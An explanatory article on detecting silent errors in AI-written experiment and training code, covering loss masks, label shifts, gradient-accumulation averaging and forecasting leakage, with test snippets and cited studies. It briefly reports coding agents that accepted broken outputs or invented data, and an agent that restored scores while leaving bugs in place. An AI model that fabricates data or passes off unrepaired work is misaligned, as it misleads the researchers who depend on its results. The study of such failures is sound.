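# Checking experiment code and analyses written by AI models

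## What silent errors in experiment code are

Experiment code is the set of scripts that prepare the data for an empirical study, train a model, score it, and compute the statistics and figures. A silent error is a mistake in this code that makes it output a wrong result even though it finishes normally. *Verifying and citing*, a set of University of Delaware course notes on programming with AI, separates "loud" errors, where the code fails to compile or run, from "quiet" ones, where it runs but gives a wrong answer. Whoever runs the code notices a loud error immediately but may not notice a quiet one for weeks, if ever.

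Scientists made silent errors long before they used AI. *scicode-lint* (2026), a paper on a tool that searches scientific Python code for mistakes of method, cites a spreadsheet by the economists Reinhart and Rogoff in which an averaging formula left out five countries. Their conclusion later influenced austerity policies. Researchers now have much of their code written by coding agents, which are AI models that edit files and run commands by themselves in response to written instructions.

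### One small study, from data to figure

Suppose a team wants to know whether extra training can make a language model less likely to adopt a user's mistaken answer. This hypothetical study contains common kinds of errors. The team has 2,400 arithmetic word problems, each with its correct answer and a message in which a user confidently proposes a wrong one.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. The training loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the training text. For a single token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Training changes the model's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps that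 lower the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, on a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

A model can do well on examples it was trained on and badly on new ones, so the team keeps 400 problems out of training as held-out test data. A grader, which may be a few lines of code or a second AI model, marks each test answer right or wrong. The results also depend on random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The computer generates these choices from a number called the random seed, so reusing the seed repeats them and changing it gives a different run.

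Errors can start when the first script loads the problems and converts each answer from text to a number. The conversion fails on "1,200" because of the comma, and the script skips any row where it fails. This removes every problem with a large answer, so the study now covers only problems with small answers. Nothing looks wrong, because the remaining rows are valid. The next script divides the problems into training and test sets. If the same problem occurs twice in the file, one copy may end up in each set, which is a simple case of data leakage (information from the test data reaching the model before the test).

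*A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a 2019 essay by Andrej Karpathy, gives an example from the training step. Training scripts often cap the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each change to the weights, so that one strange example cannot throw the model off course. If a programmer caps the loss L at c by mistake, the script minimises min(L, c) instead of L. Wherever L is above c, small changes to the weights leave the capped value at c, so its gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from the examples it does worst on. The loss curve can still fall as expected. A mistake in the loss mask, which marks the tokens that count towards the loss, can do as much harm and be as hard to notice.

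The next error is in scoring, where the grader looks for the text "$5" and rejects "5 dollars". *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, a blog post by zihaoliu, reports this fault in a real benchmark. If the model wrote 60 of its correct answers to the 400 test problems in the "5 dollars" form before fine-tuning, then picked up the dollar sign from the training examples, its measured accuracy rises by 15 percentage points even though its resistance to users' wrong suggestions has not changed.

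The team repeats the training with five seeds and tests each of the five models on the same 400 problems. The statistics script pools the results as 2,000 independent observations. The standard error of a proportion p over n independent observations is √(p(1 − p)/n), so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point. But if the five models mostly get the same problems right, the results contain little more information than 400 independent observations, and the standard error should be nearer 2.3 points. The error bars are too short by a factor of up to √5. Finally, the plotting script sorts the model names alphabetically but leaves the scores in the order the runs finished, so each bar is labeled with the other model's name.

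Real analyses contain similar errors. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI reviewers with human ones on a set of time-series analyses. The AI reviewers raised faults that the human reviewers had not, including data loaded in reverse date order, observations that disappeared without notice, a yearly cycle of 365 days for markets that trade on about 252, and numbers typed into the report that did not match the code's output.

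### Why research code is hard to check

Tests for scientific code are hard to write because researchers usually don't know the correct result in advance, according to *Writing scientific code using agents*, a guide from Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle. Finding that result is the purpose of the experiment. An accountant testing a payroll program, by contrast, can work out on paper what a given employee should receive.

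Bugs in neural network code can also go unnoticed because training can compensate for them. Karpathy gives the example of a script that adds mirrored copies to a set of images without swapping the labels "left" and "right" on the copies. The network can still work "pretty well" because it can learn to recognise mirrored images and reverse its answer for them. In his experience, most misconfigured networks train without raising an error but perform a bit worse than they should. Without a correct version for comparison, a researcher has little reason to suspect a bug.

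A bug can also look like a discovery. *scicode-lint* notes that mistakes of method in machine learning tend to inflate scores, which makes the results look good. In safety research, a bad result can be hard to tell from a good one even in principle. zihaoliu describes an experiment on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring rule to get a high score without doing the task. If a bug makes the reward zero whatever the model does, the model has nothing to exploit and behaves more or less at random, so it appears to have stopped cheating.

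Researchers also mostly scrutinize results that disappoint them. In *Fooling Ourselves*, Nuzzo (2015) describes how the statistician Andrew Gelman learned from a student in 2013 that he had got the sign of a variable wrong in a paper published five years earlier. Gelman said that coding errors often give absurd results, which prompt a search for the cause, but this time the results "seemed perfectly reasonable". Nuzzo also cites a 2004 study of three molecular-biology laboratories, where scientists blamed the way they had run the experiment for 88% of unexpected results and gave expected results little or no scrutiny.

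Uneven checking of this kind biases the errors that survive, even if the original errors favour neither side. For example, of 100 faulty analyses, 50 might have errors that favour the researchers' hopes and 50 might have errors that go against them. If the researchers recheck 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, and every recheck fixes the error, 45 errors remain in the first group and 5 in the second. Nuzzo also reports an analysis of more than 250 psychology papers that found a similar bias. When a p-value (the usual measure of statistical significance) was wrong enough to change whether the result counted as significant, over 90% of the mistakes went the way the authors expected. Generous rounding could explain some of these mistakes. Some physicists guard against biased checking with blind analysis, in which a program shifts the data by a hidden amount and reveals that amount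 only after everyone has agreed on the method.

### What changes when a model writes the code

The amount of AI-written code has grown. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that the daily volume of code per engineer over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define "contribution", and that Anthropic admits that no third party has verified several of its internal metrics. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google's chief executive put the AI-generated share of new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the changes.

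Both companies sell coding tools and both report on themselves. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* was sceptical of an earlier 90% figure for Anthropic, from 2025. These shares also don't describe experiment code in particular. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explained that the company's figure for May 2026, over 80%, counted lines merged into production, while the figure of 90% or more that its leaders had given in public was an estimate that also included scripts and experimental code. The same essay put code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 at 8 times the 2024 level, so the multiple of 45 in the later filing may be based on a different count. Even the smaller multiple makes checking harder, because an engineer who spends as many hours on code as before has an eighth of the time for each line. Anthropic says that human review has become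 a bottleneck.

The code also looks good. A script that a person wrote in a hurry often has visible weak spots, such as a half-finished function or a comment expressing doubt, whereas an agent's script tends to be tidy throughout. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent's mistakes in scientific software as syntactically valid and plausible in context but wrong in meaning. Automated checks missed one of them, and people found it only through adversarial review and extensive testing.

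Some of these errors come from habits that work well in other software. A web server should keep running whatever users send it, so good commercial code handles errors and continues. As the Fred Hutch guide explains, agents have learned this style and bring it to research, where the author wants the program to stop as soon as something unexpected happens. This leads to silent fallbacks, where code replaces a failed step with a default value and continues without reporting it. In the invented study, a script that cannot find the fine-tuned model might load the first model it does find. The team would then compare the original model with itself and report that fine-tuning has no effect. *AIRA* (2026), a proposed procedure for inspecting AI-written code, treats silent failure as the characteristic fault of such code, and as one that ordinary review is poorly prepared to catch because human programmers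 produce it less often.

Missing checks do similar damage because they let bad values through and the script still finishes, as it does when a fallback hides a failure. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Tambon and colleagues in which 35% of model-written code was less robust than human-written code, and missing conditional checks accounted for more than 90% of the deficiencies.

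The least visible change is in who makes the small decisions. A script of a few hundred lines contains dozens that no methods section mentions, such as whether a blank reply counts as wrong or is left out of the average, how to round, and at what length to cut off an answer. Someone who writes the script by hand has to consider each one, if only briefly, and may remember the choice even if it was a bad one. When an agent writes the script, the file still contains these choices, but nobody on the team made them.

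An agent may not notice that its own result is wrong. *PRBench* (2026), which tested agents on reproducing physics papers, found that they almost never traced a strange output back to its cause. In one electrodynamics task, the scripts ran to the end but produced no output. The agents typically accepted such results as valid, and in the worst cases they invented data. Later agents may do better. Still, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents in its own research succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 35% of those that involved launching them. Success rates can also miss silent errors. Anthropic counts a coding session as successful if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly did the task without needing correction, but a mistake that nobody noticed would not have led to a correction.

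### Five ways of checking

Researchers have five broad ways to establish that a result from experiment code is right. They differ in what the checker looks at.

- Reading the code: going through the script and comparing what each line does with what the study requires. A reader can find a decision that leaves no trace in the output, such as the rule that skips unreadable rows. How much of the code a researcher must read is a matter of dispute.
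- Testing its behaviour: running a piece of the code on chosen inputs and checking what comes out, for example by giving the grader "5 dollars". A property-based test checks a rule that must hold for all inputs (shuffling the test problems must not change the accuracy, say) on many generated inputs.
- Running controls: putting the whole experiment through conditions in which the researcher already knows how it should end. In a positive control the correct result is known in advance and should appear. Karpathy trains on as few as two examples and expects the loss to fall to its lowest achievable value; if it does not, there is a bug. In a negative control no effect can exist, so any effect found is an error, as when a team compares a model with an exact copy of itself.
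- Recomputing the result independently: writing a second program for the same calculation, preferably without looking at the first. Running the two on the same input and examining every disagreement is a differential test. The Fred Hutch guide recommends a version with plain nested loops, "horribly slow but obviously correct", as the standard for a fast one.
- Reading the agent's transcript: going through the full record of what the agent wrote, ran and saw during the task. The record can contain abandoned runs and changed settings that the final code no longer shows. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* describes an evaluation by Luo and colleagues (2025) of two systems that carry out whole studies by themselves. Its authors found faults such as choosing among results after seeing them, which a reader of the finished paper could easily miss, and they needed the logs and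 the code to detect them.

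## Training code: a fine-tuning script with the wrong loss mask

Fine-tuning a language model to answer questions usually means training it on prompts followed by the answers it should give. The model needs the prompt to predict the answer, but only the answer tokens should count towards the loss. In the hypothetical study above, each prompt contains a user's confident wrong answer, so a script that includes the prompt tokens in the loss would train the model to write the mistakes it should learn to resist.

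The loss mask excludes the prompt from the loss. Scripts that use Hugging Face's Transformers library usually express the mask through the labels, a list with one entry per token in the sequence. Each label is either a token that the model should predict or −100, and the loss function skips every position labeled −100.

### A loss that falls while the answers stay bad

In this constructed example, a coding agent copies the input tokens into the labels but forgets to replace the prompt labels with −100. The loss then covers 90 prompt tokens with a loss of 1.0 each and 10 answer tokens with a loss of 3.0 each, so the script reports an average loss of (90 × 1.0 + 10 × 3.0) / 100 = 1.2.

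Training lowers the loss to 0.2 on prompt tokens and 2.9 on answer tokens. The reported loss is now (90 × 0.2 + 10 × 2.9) / 100 = 0.47, a drop of 61%, and the curve looks like that of a successful run. But the answers have hardly improved, because a fall in loss from 3.0 to 2.9 means that the probability the model gives the correct token rose only from about 5.0% to about 5.5%. With the right mask, the script would have reported that small fall, and the researcher would have started looking for the cause.

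A mask can also exclude too much. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training code, which found a fault in the loss mask for the model GLM-5.3-Flash. The mask left out the token that ends a reply, so training never taught the model to stop. One way to make this mistake is to use the same token for padding and for the end of a reply, then set the label to −100 wherever that token appears. The loss still falls as usual because every other token of the answer counts, but the trained model's replies run on until they reach the length limit.

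### Labels shifted twice

To compute the loss, the code has to pair the model's prediction at position 1 with the token at position 2, and so on. Transformers does this inside the model, so the labels should be a plain copy of the input tokens, with −100 where needed. Many hand-written training loops shift the labels during data preparation instead. If an agent combines the two conventions, the labels move by two places. For the sentence "The sky is blue today", the targets become:

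| Last token read | Correct target | Target after a double shift |
|---|---|---|
| The | sky | is |
| sky | is | blue |
| is | blue | today |
| blue | today | none |

The model now learns to predict two tokens ahead. A user in the Hugging Face forum thread *Where does the Transformers do the target text shifting in causal LM?* warned of this "two token gap" and asked the library's developers to document the automatic shift more clearly.

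The convention has also varied within the library. Lightrun's *Different result in AutoModelForCausalLM*, a copy of a bug report, points out that BartForCausalLM did not shift the labels although other model classes did. An older correction, Transformers' *Shifting labels for causal LM when using label smoother*, fixed a training option that moved the loss calculation from the model to the training loop, where nothing shifted the labels. So a script that is right for one model or setting can be wrong for another.

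If the code doesn't shift the labels, the target at each position is the token that the model has just read. Copying is easy to learn, so the loss falls fast. In *Bug Report*, kxzxvbk reported a missing shift in a published model's loss code and said it had taken three days to find.

Both shift errors pass Karpathy's test of training on a few examples, usually called overfitting one batch. The next token and the token two places ahead both stay the same in a fixed batch, so a model with millions of weights can memorise either. The test checks that the model can fit the targets the script supplies, whether or not those targets are correct.

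*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) measured how much this test misses by injecting 17 kinds of silent bug into 103 working models, mostly from public libraries, which gave 1,411 faulty versions. Overfitting one batch detected 24% of them, and 22% on a separate set of 191 models. It did well on some kinds of bug, such as a learning rate of zero (89%), but detected none of the 27 cases where the model ignored its attention mask (explained below). Gwardys counted the test as passed if the loss dropped by 10% within 100 steps, so a researcher who insists on a loss near zero may catch more bugs, but would still miss a double shift.

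The test is more useful if the overfitted model generates the answer itself. If the script shifts the labels twice, a model that has memorised "The sky is blue today" continues "The" with "is". It never saw "The is" in training, so the text after that stops making sense. If the script doesn't shift the labels at all, the model repeats the last word. A model trained without a loss mask still passes this test, because it has memorised both the prompt and the answer.

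### Averages across micro-batches

A batch is the group of examples used for one update to the weights. If a batch does not fit in the memory of the GPU (the processor that does the training), the script splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same result as training on the whole batch at once.

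Suppose one micro-batch has 10 answer tokens with a loss of 3.0 each, and another has 90 with a loss of 1.0 each. The mean over all 100 tokens is (30 + 90) / 100 = 1.2. A script that averages within each micro-batch and then averages the two results gets (3.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 2.0. The gradient is also wrong, because each token should have a weight of 1/100, but those in the short micro-batch have 1/20 and those in the long one 1/180. A token in the short micro-batch therefore counts nine times as much. The training objective then depends on how the examples are grouped, so two teams with otherwise identical settings train on different objectives if memory limits lead them to use different micro-batch sizes.

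Public training libraries contained this error until late 2024. *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, reports that one developer noticed the discrepancy in 2021 and another rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth kept the effective batch at 16 examples and found that training loss was higher when it used more micro-batches. When it left out the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, which showed that the fault was in the denominator and not in rounding errors during addition, as some people had thought.

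Unsloth also offered a proof that the mean of means always exceeds the correct loss. The proof assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, which makes the loss per token higher in short sequences. Without that assumption, the mean of means can be too high or too low. If the 10 tokens have a loss of 1.0 each and the 90 have a loss of 3.0 each, the mean over all tokens is 2.8, while the mean of means is still 2.0.

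One day after Unsloth's post, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) announced a correction to the company's training loop, the Trainer. The new code adds up the token losses and divides by the number of tokens that count toward the loss across all the micro-batches. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), a blog post later that month, explained that four micro-batches of 8 examples equal one batch of 32 only if the outputs all have the same length, which is rarely true of text.

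The same few lines kept causing problems. In the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of version 4.46.1 reported a much larger loss with accumulation switched on. The Unsloth contributor mmathew23, who submitted a fix, said that version 4.57 divided the loss twice for some models. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks*, a 2025 study of bug reports, includes a similar complaint about DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library for large training runs.

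Scripts with their own loss function still need care. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* documentation explains that the Trainer passes the function a count called `num_items_in_batch`, which the function has to divide by. If the function does not accept the count, the Trainer divides by the number of micro-batches instead, which brings back the mean of means if the function returns an average. For an ordinary language model, the count is the number of tokens to predict. The name is easy to misread, and jiosephlee asked in *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation* whether it meant the number of examples.

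### Tests to run before training

The tests below assume PyTorch (the neural network library that Transformers runs on), a loaded `model`, and its `tokenizer`, which converts text to tokens and back. They also assume a `batch` from the script's own data loader, since a batch made for the test could be right while the script's batches are wrong. Calling `model.eval()` first turns off dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values to zero and would make otherwise identical runs differ.

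**Print the tokens that count.** This code prints each token the model has just read, followed by the token it has to predict:

```python
ids = batch["input_ids"][0]
labels = batch["labels"][0]
for i in range(len(ids) - 1):
    target = labels[i + 1]        # the shift inside the library
    if target != -100:
        print(repr(tokenizer.decode(ids[i])), "->",
              repr(tokenizer.decode(target)))
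```

The right-hand column should contain the whole answer, including the token that ends it, and nothing from the prompt. Each token on the right should reappear on the left one line further down. If it reappears two lines down, the script has shifted the labels itself. A researcher should look at several examples, including the longest, because cutting off long sequences can remove the whole answer. The test catches a missing mask, a mask that covers the end token and a double shift. It cannot detect a model that departs from the library's convention, because the `i + 1` in the code assumes the shift takes place. It also doesn't check averaging.

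**Checking the starting loss.** A model with random weights should give each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of about 1/V. Its loss should therefore be close to −ln(1/V) = ln V, which is 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000.

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(input_ids=batch["input_ids"],
                attention_mask=batch["attention_mask"],
                labels=batch["labels"])
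print(out.loss.item(), math.log(model.config.vocab_size))
```

A script that sums the losses instead of averaging them fails this test. Some correct models also fail it. Gwardys found image classifiers in a public library whose starting loss was two to six times the expected value because of how the library sets the initial weights. The test can't detect the other errors in this section because, when every token has a loss of about 10.8, the mean is also about 10.8 regardless of which tokens the mask selects, how the labels are shifted or how the script averages.

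Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, whose loss should be far below ln V, so the comparison needs another known value. One option is to calculate the loss on a single unpadded example directly from the model's outputs. Here `ids` has one row, `labels` holds the script's labels for it, and `start` is the position of the first answer token:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(input_ids=ids, labels=labels)
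logp = out.logits[0].float().log_softmax(-1)
n = ids.shape[1]
by_hand = -sum(logp[i - 1, ids[0, i]] for i in range(start, n)) / (n - start)
print(out.loss.item(), by_hand.item())
```

In the constructed example, the script's loss would be 1.2 and the loss computed by hand would be 3.0. A double shift or a missing shift also produces a mismatch. The test computes both losses from the same model outputs, so it cannot detect a fault in the model itself, such as incorrectly loaded weights.

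For that, the researcher needs a value from outside the script. Wen and colleagues found a conversion error that transposed some of the weight matrices of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The matrices are square, so their shapes stayed correct and no error appeared. Training started at a loss of 17.08, where a correct load gives 1.48. Even without knowing the correct value, someone could have seen that 17.08 was impossible for a working model, because a uniform guess gives a loss that high only with a vocabulary of about 26 million tokens. The loss still fell during training, and the run passed the checks for stability.

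Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, got an outside value to check against by building the same fine-tuning pipeline twice, on two software stacks that share no code. Before the first training step, both gave a loss of 3.672389 on the test data. The comparison uncovered 17 faults. The fault that most affected the trained model was in how the script turned the medical questions and answers into text for the model. It moved the test loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults did and about a tenth of the total improvement from fine-tuning. Two implementations can agree and both be wrong if the people who wrote them misread the specification in the same way.

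**Compare an example alone and in a padded batch.** The sequences in a batch must all have the same length, so the script fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. The attention mask marks the padding so that the model ignores it. A sequence should then give the same output whether or not it has longer neighbours:

```python
tokenizer.padding_side = "left"
one = tokenizer([short_text], return_tensors="pt")
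two = tokenizer([short_text, long_text], padding=True, return_tensors="pt")
pos = (two["attention_mask"].cumsum(-1) - 1).clamp(min=0)
n = one["input_ids"].shape[1]
a = model(**one).logits[0]
b = model(**two, position_ids=pos).logits[0, -n:]
print((a - b).abs().max())
```

The padding has to go on the left. In a model that predicts the next token, each output depends only on the current token and those before it, so with padding on the right, the outputs for the real tokens would agree even if the model ignored the mask. The `pos` line numbers the real tokens from zero because some models would otherwise process the short text as if it began in the middle of a document.

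The difference should be tiny but need not be zero. Gwardys had to correct his own tool after it raised a false alarm over rounding on a GPU. He also used a test of this kind to find real faults. Three models in Transformers (YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant) ignored the attention mask, so padding changed their predictions. In GCViT, an image classifier from another public library, a line of code assigned information about one image to parts of another. The outputs for an image changed by up to 0.01, compared with an average size of 0.21, depending on which other images were in the batch.

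*A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* explains that training can also hide this kind of mixing, because the network learns to ignore data from the other examples. The padded-batch test does not check the labels, so it does not catch a wrong loss mask or a double shift.

**Change a later token.** The outputs at earlier positions should not move:

```python
k = ids.shape[1] // 2
changed = ids.clone()
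changed[0, k] = (changed[0, k] + 1) % model.config.vocab_size
diff = (model(ids).logits - model(changed).logits).abs().amax(-1)[0]
print(diff[:k].max(), diff[k:].max())
```

The first number should be about zero and the second clearly larger. If both are zero, the change never reached the output and the test is inconclusive. If the first number is large, the model has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. Its training loss will look excellent, but it will generate poor text because those tokens don't exist yet at generation time. An agent that codes its own attention layer can cause this by leaving out one line.

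This test also misses all the label errors. In particular, it passes a script with no shift between inputs and targets, because each target is then a token the model is allowed to see. Scripts that pack several documents into one sequence also need the reverse test, which checks that changing a token in one document doesn't change the outputs for the next.

None of these tests detects a mean of means, but the researcher can check for one by computing the gradient of the same batch twice, once as a whole and once in micro-batches, and comparing the results. The answers in the batch must differ in length, because the two averages are the same when the lengths are equal.

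### Tools that look for silent training errors

Researchers have begun to automate such tests. *Plumbline* compares each part of a training run with a reference that the code under test did not produce, such as the model's official release files or a separate calculation at higher precision. Its data check is a more thorough version of printing the tokens. It runs every training example through the pipeline and compares all tokens and labels with those from the official tools.

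In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied Plumbline to five newly released models on three training frameworks (one model on only one framework). They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. The largest group of silent problems, 11, were tokens or loss masks that differed from the official release. Plumbline's part-by-part checks were the first to find 29 of the 32. Trial runs that checked whether training stayed stable were the first to find only one, and at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed those trials.

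One of these problems would have passed every test described above. A framework stored the weights as 16-bit numbers to save memory. Near 0.01, consecutive numbers in this format are about 0.00006 apart, so adding an update of 0.000005 and rounding gives back the old weight. In one step, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same, while the loss looked normal. Comparing the weights before and after a step reveals this.

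A coding agent operates Plumbline and chooses which checks to run, but it cannot change how the results are judged, which is fixed in each version of the system. A human approves the plan and confirms every problem. Wherever a tolerance might hide a fault, Plumbline injects that fault into a copy of the data and accepts the check only if the check catches the fault. Amazon's figures count the problems that Plumbline found, and nobody knows how many it missed. Plumbline also needs a trusted reference, and one of the main checks gave no verdict on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because no such reference existed.

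Gwardys's *torchtest2* runs 18 checks on a single batch in about a second, without any reference. On 191 models that he had kept aside while developing it, it detected 78% of the injected bugs, compared with 40% for a similar older tool. It raised a failure on 6% of the healthy models, and more than half of those alarms were correct findings. Gwardys wrote both the tool and most of the bugs, so he also tried it on bugs that other researchers had collected. Of 28 reproduced PyTorch bugs, nine were silent, and a test of the model could detect only three of those. In a second collection, the figure was three out of 18. Most of the others were in the training loop, the data pipeline or the framework. A wrong loss mask belongs to that group, so a clean report from this tool is little evidence that the mask is correct. The smaller *neural net checklist* packages the starting-loss, batch and overfitting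 tests as ready-made assertions, and it has the same limit.

Other tools monitor the training run itself. Gwardys describes TrainCheck (2025), which derives rules from records of correct runs and detected 18 of 20 real silent errors, most of them in large distributed runs, compilers or frameworks. *TTrace* (2025), which covers training spread over many GPUs, detected all 11 known silent bugs that its developers reproduced and three new ones in Nvidia's software, which Nvidia confirmed. General-purpose detection is unlikely, according to *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), because the correct result depends on the operation, the input and the context, so each case needs its own test.

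Researchers can also ask an agent to find the bugs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, a set of repair tasks. In one of them, a pass through the data finishes without processing any batches. The agent has to reproduce the bug, fix it and run a command that demonstrates the fix, and an explanation alone does not count.

*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 22 machine-learning projects into which another agent had inserted bugs. The agents did not know what the bugs were. A project counted as fully repaired if its score returned to at least 99% of the original and an AI judge confirmed that each bug was gone. Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 95.5% of the projects with one bug, but only 13.6% of those with ten. If it had fixed each of the ten bugs independently and as reliably as a single bug, it would have fully repaired about 63%. It still recovered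 92% of the original score on average on the ten-bug projects. It often restored the score while leaving individual bugs in the code, so a researcher who asks an agent to repair a training script and checks only the score could easily miss the remaining bugs.

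## Data leakage: forecasting experiments with suspiciously low error

Data leakage inflates scores, so it tends to escape scrutiny. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) cites a survey in which Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in 648 published papers from 30 scientific fields. Coding agents make the same mistake. When they run dozens of experiments in a row, one with leakage can rank first and influence the experiments that follow.

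### Two electricity results that were too good

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the bank Morgan Stanley in which AI agents plan, write and run up to 50 experiments on a dataset without human help. Before the experiments start, one agent writes the shared evaluation code, which splits the data and computes the score. A second agent, the Critic, searches that code for leakage and other errors, and a third tests it. Other agents then propose models, train them and rank them on a leaderboard. They also keep a file of lessons that every later experiment uses.

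One campaign, run with GPT-5.2, was about forecasting electricity. Several of its root mean squared errors (RMSE) were implausibly low, including 21.82 for an ensemble (a combination of several models' forecasts) and 89.19 for LightGBM, a method that adds up many small decision trees. RMSE is the square root of the average squared forecast error, in the same unit as the quantity forecast. Hogan and colleagues think the likely cause was leakage in feature engineering, the code that turns raw data into the model's inputs, but they do not identify the feature. The system flagged the values in its progress reports but did not exclude them.

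Hogan and colleagues neither describe the electricity task nor give a baseline for it, and an RMSE is hard to interpret without one because its size depends on the unit. Their traffic campaign does have a baseline. The task was to predict how busy the roads would be at 862 sensors near San Francisco in each of the next 24 hours. Repeating the value from the same hour a week earlier gave an RMSE of 0.0287. The best model reached 0.02142 (25% lower), and a model that GPT-5.2 wrote in a single attempt reached 0.02686 (6% lower). On a similar task, an error 80% below the one-week baseline would be a good reason to read the feature code.

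It is also odd that the ensemble's electricity error is about a quarter of LightGBM's. Averaging n forecasts with independent and equally large errors divides the RMSE by √n, so a 4.1-fold reduction would take about 17 models as good as LightGBM. Real forecast errors are far from independent, because an unexpectedly cold evening causes errors in every model's forecast at once. In the traffic campaign, averaging the three best models from Claude Opus 4.6 gave 0.02183, slightly worse than the best one alone. Unless the electricity ensemble contained models far better than LightGBM, its score is hard to explain without leakage.

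Hogan and colleagues sort the failures in their campaigns into three tiers:

- Programmatic errors make an experiment crash, for example because the GPU runs out of memory. The failure rate in GPT-5.2's electricity campaign was 55%, the highest of all, mostly because of changes in a new version of PyTorch. The agents can often repair such errors themselves.
- Evaluation errors are silent errors that affect the score. The electricity results belong here, as do traffic scores from trial runs on 10 forecasts that appeared on the leaderboard beside scores from all 6,034. Errors in graders are of this kind too.
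- Strategic failures waste the budget. In one traffic campaign, the agents spent 14 of 50 experiments on corrections to a model's output that did not help.

The system's safeguards suit the first tier best. An agent called the Supervisor steps in when more than 40% of recent experiments have failed, but a leaking experiment finishes and scores well, which lowers that percentage. The Critic checks the shared evaluation code before the experiments begin, but other agents write many of the features later, which may be why it missed the electricity leak.

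### Features built from future values

A forecast may use only what someone would know when making it. Suppose an agent has hourly electricity consumption in a column called `load` and has to forecast the next 24 hours. In this constructed example, it adds two features:

```python
df["last_hour"] = df["load"].shift(1)
df["recent"] = df["load"].rolling(2).mean()
```

The first feature is the load one hour earlier. For a forecast made at midnight, that value is known for the first hour of the day but not for the other 23. The second averages each hour with the one before, so it includes the value the model has to predict. If m is that average, the load at hour t is 2m − (load at hour t − 1), and a model with both features can compute the load exactly. Decision trees can only approximate this formula, so LightGBM's error would be very low but not zero. Adding `.shift(24)` after `.mean()` and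 replacing `shift(1)` with `shift(24)` removes both leaks.

The Critic caught similar errors in other campaigns. In an exchange-rate campaign, a measure of recent volatility used the current day's closing price, which nobody would have had at the time of the forecast. In the traffic campaign, the window of past values could extend into the forecast period if the history was too short to fill it.

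A researcher can search for such leaks without reading the feature code. The test changes every value after a chosen moment and checks whether the features for the next 24 hours change as well. It assumes that `make_features` returns only the model's inputs and that the table has one row per hour:

```python
rows = (df.index > cut) & (df.index <= cut + pd.Timedelta(hours=24))
altered = df.copy()
altered.loc[altered.index > cut, "load"] = 1e6
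a = make_features(df)[rows]
b = make_features(altered)[rows]
print([c for c in a if not a[c].equals(b[c])])
```

The code prints the names of the features that depend on the future. The traffic error could occur only in the first test window, so the researcher should repeat the test for several values of `cut`, including the earliest one in use. The test misses leaks that were already in the raw data. For example, if the electricity company corrects a meter reading weeks later and stores it under the original hour, the table contains information that a forecaster would not have had.

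### Normalising, duplicates and choosing on the test data

Roth measured the effects of several kinds of leakage by running a correct and a leaking version of the same analysis on 2,047 public datasets. The datasets were tables with a yes-or-no outcome and a median of about 1,900 rows. Roth scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

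| Mistake | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Normalising before the split | 0.000 |
| Copying test rows into the training data (10% duplication) | +0.004 to +0.024, depending on the model |
| Splitting at random when the data drift over time | +0.023 |
| Choosing the best of 10 configurations by test score | +0.040 |

Normalising means rescaling the inputs, usually by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Textbooks warn against computing these from all the rows before splitting the data, because the test rows then influence the scale. Roth found that this had almost no effect, even with only 50 rows, but the result applies to tables of independent rows and may not hold for forecasting. If a script normalises each time series using its mean over the whole period, a series whose training values are mostly below zero has to rise later, and a model can learn that pattern.

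Duplicates matter more for models that can memorise single rows. Naive Bayes, which keeps only a summary of each input variable, gained the least from them, and decision trees without a size limit gained the most. Scripts often create duplicates by copying rows of a rare class to balance the data. If this happens before the split, copies of the same row end up in both the training and test sets. In Roth's experiment, this raised the AUC by 0.247 with 50 rows and by 0.069 with 2,000.

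The random split has a similar effect when the data change over time, because the model trains on rows from the same weeks as the test rows. The 0.023 figure comes from only 14 datasets with genuine timestamps.

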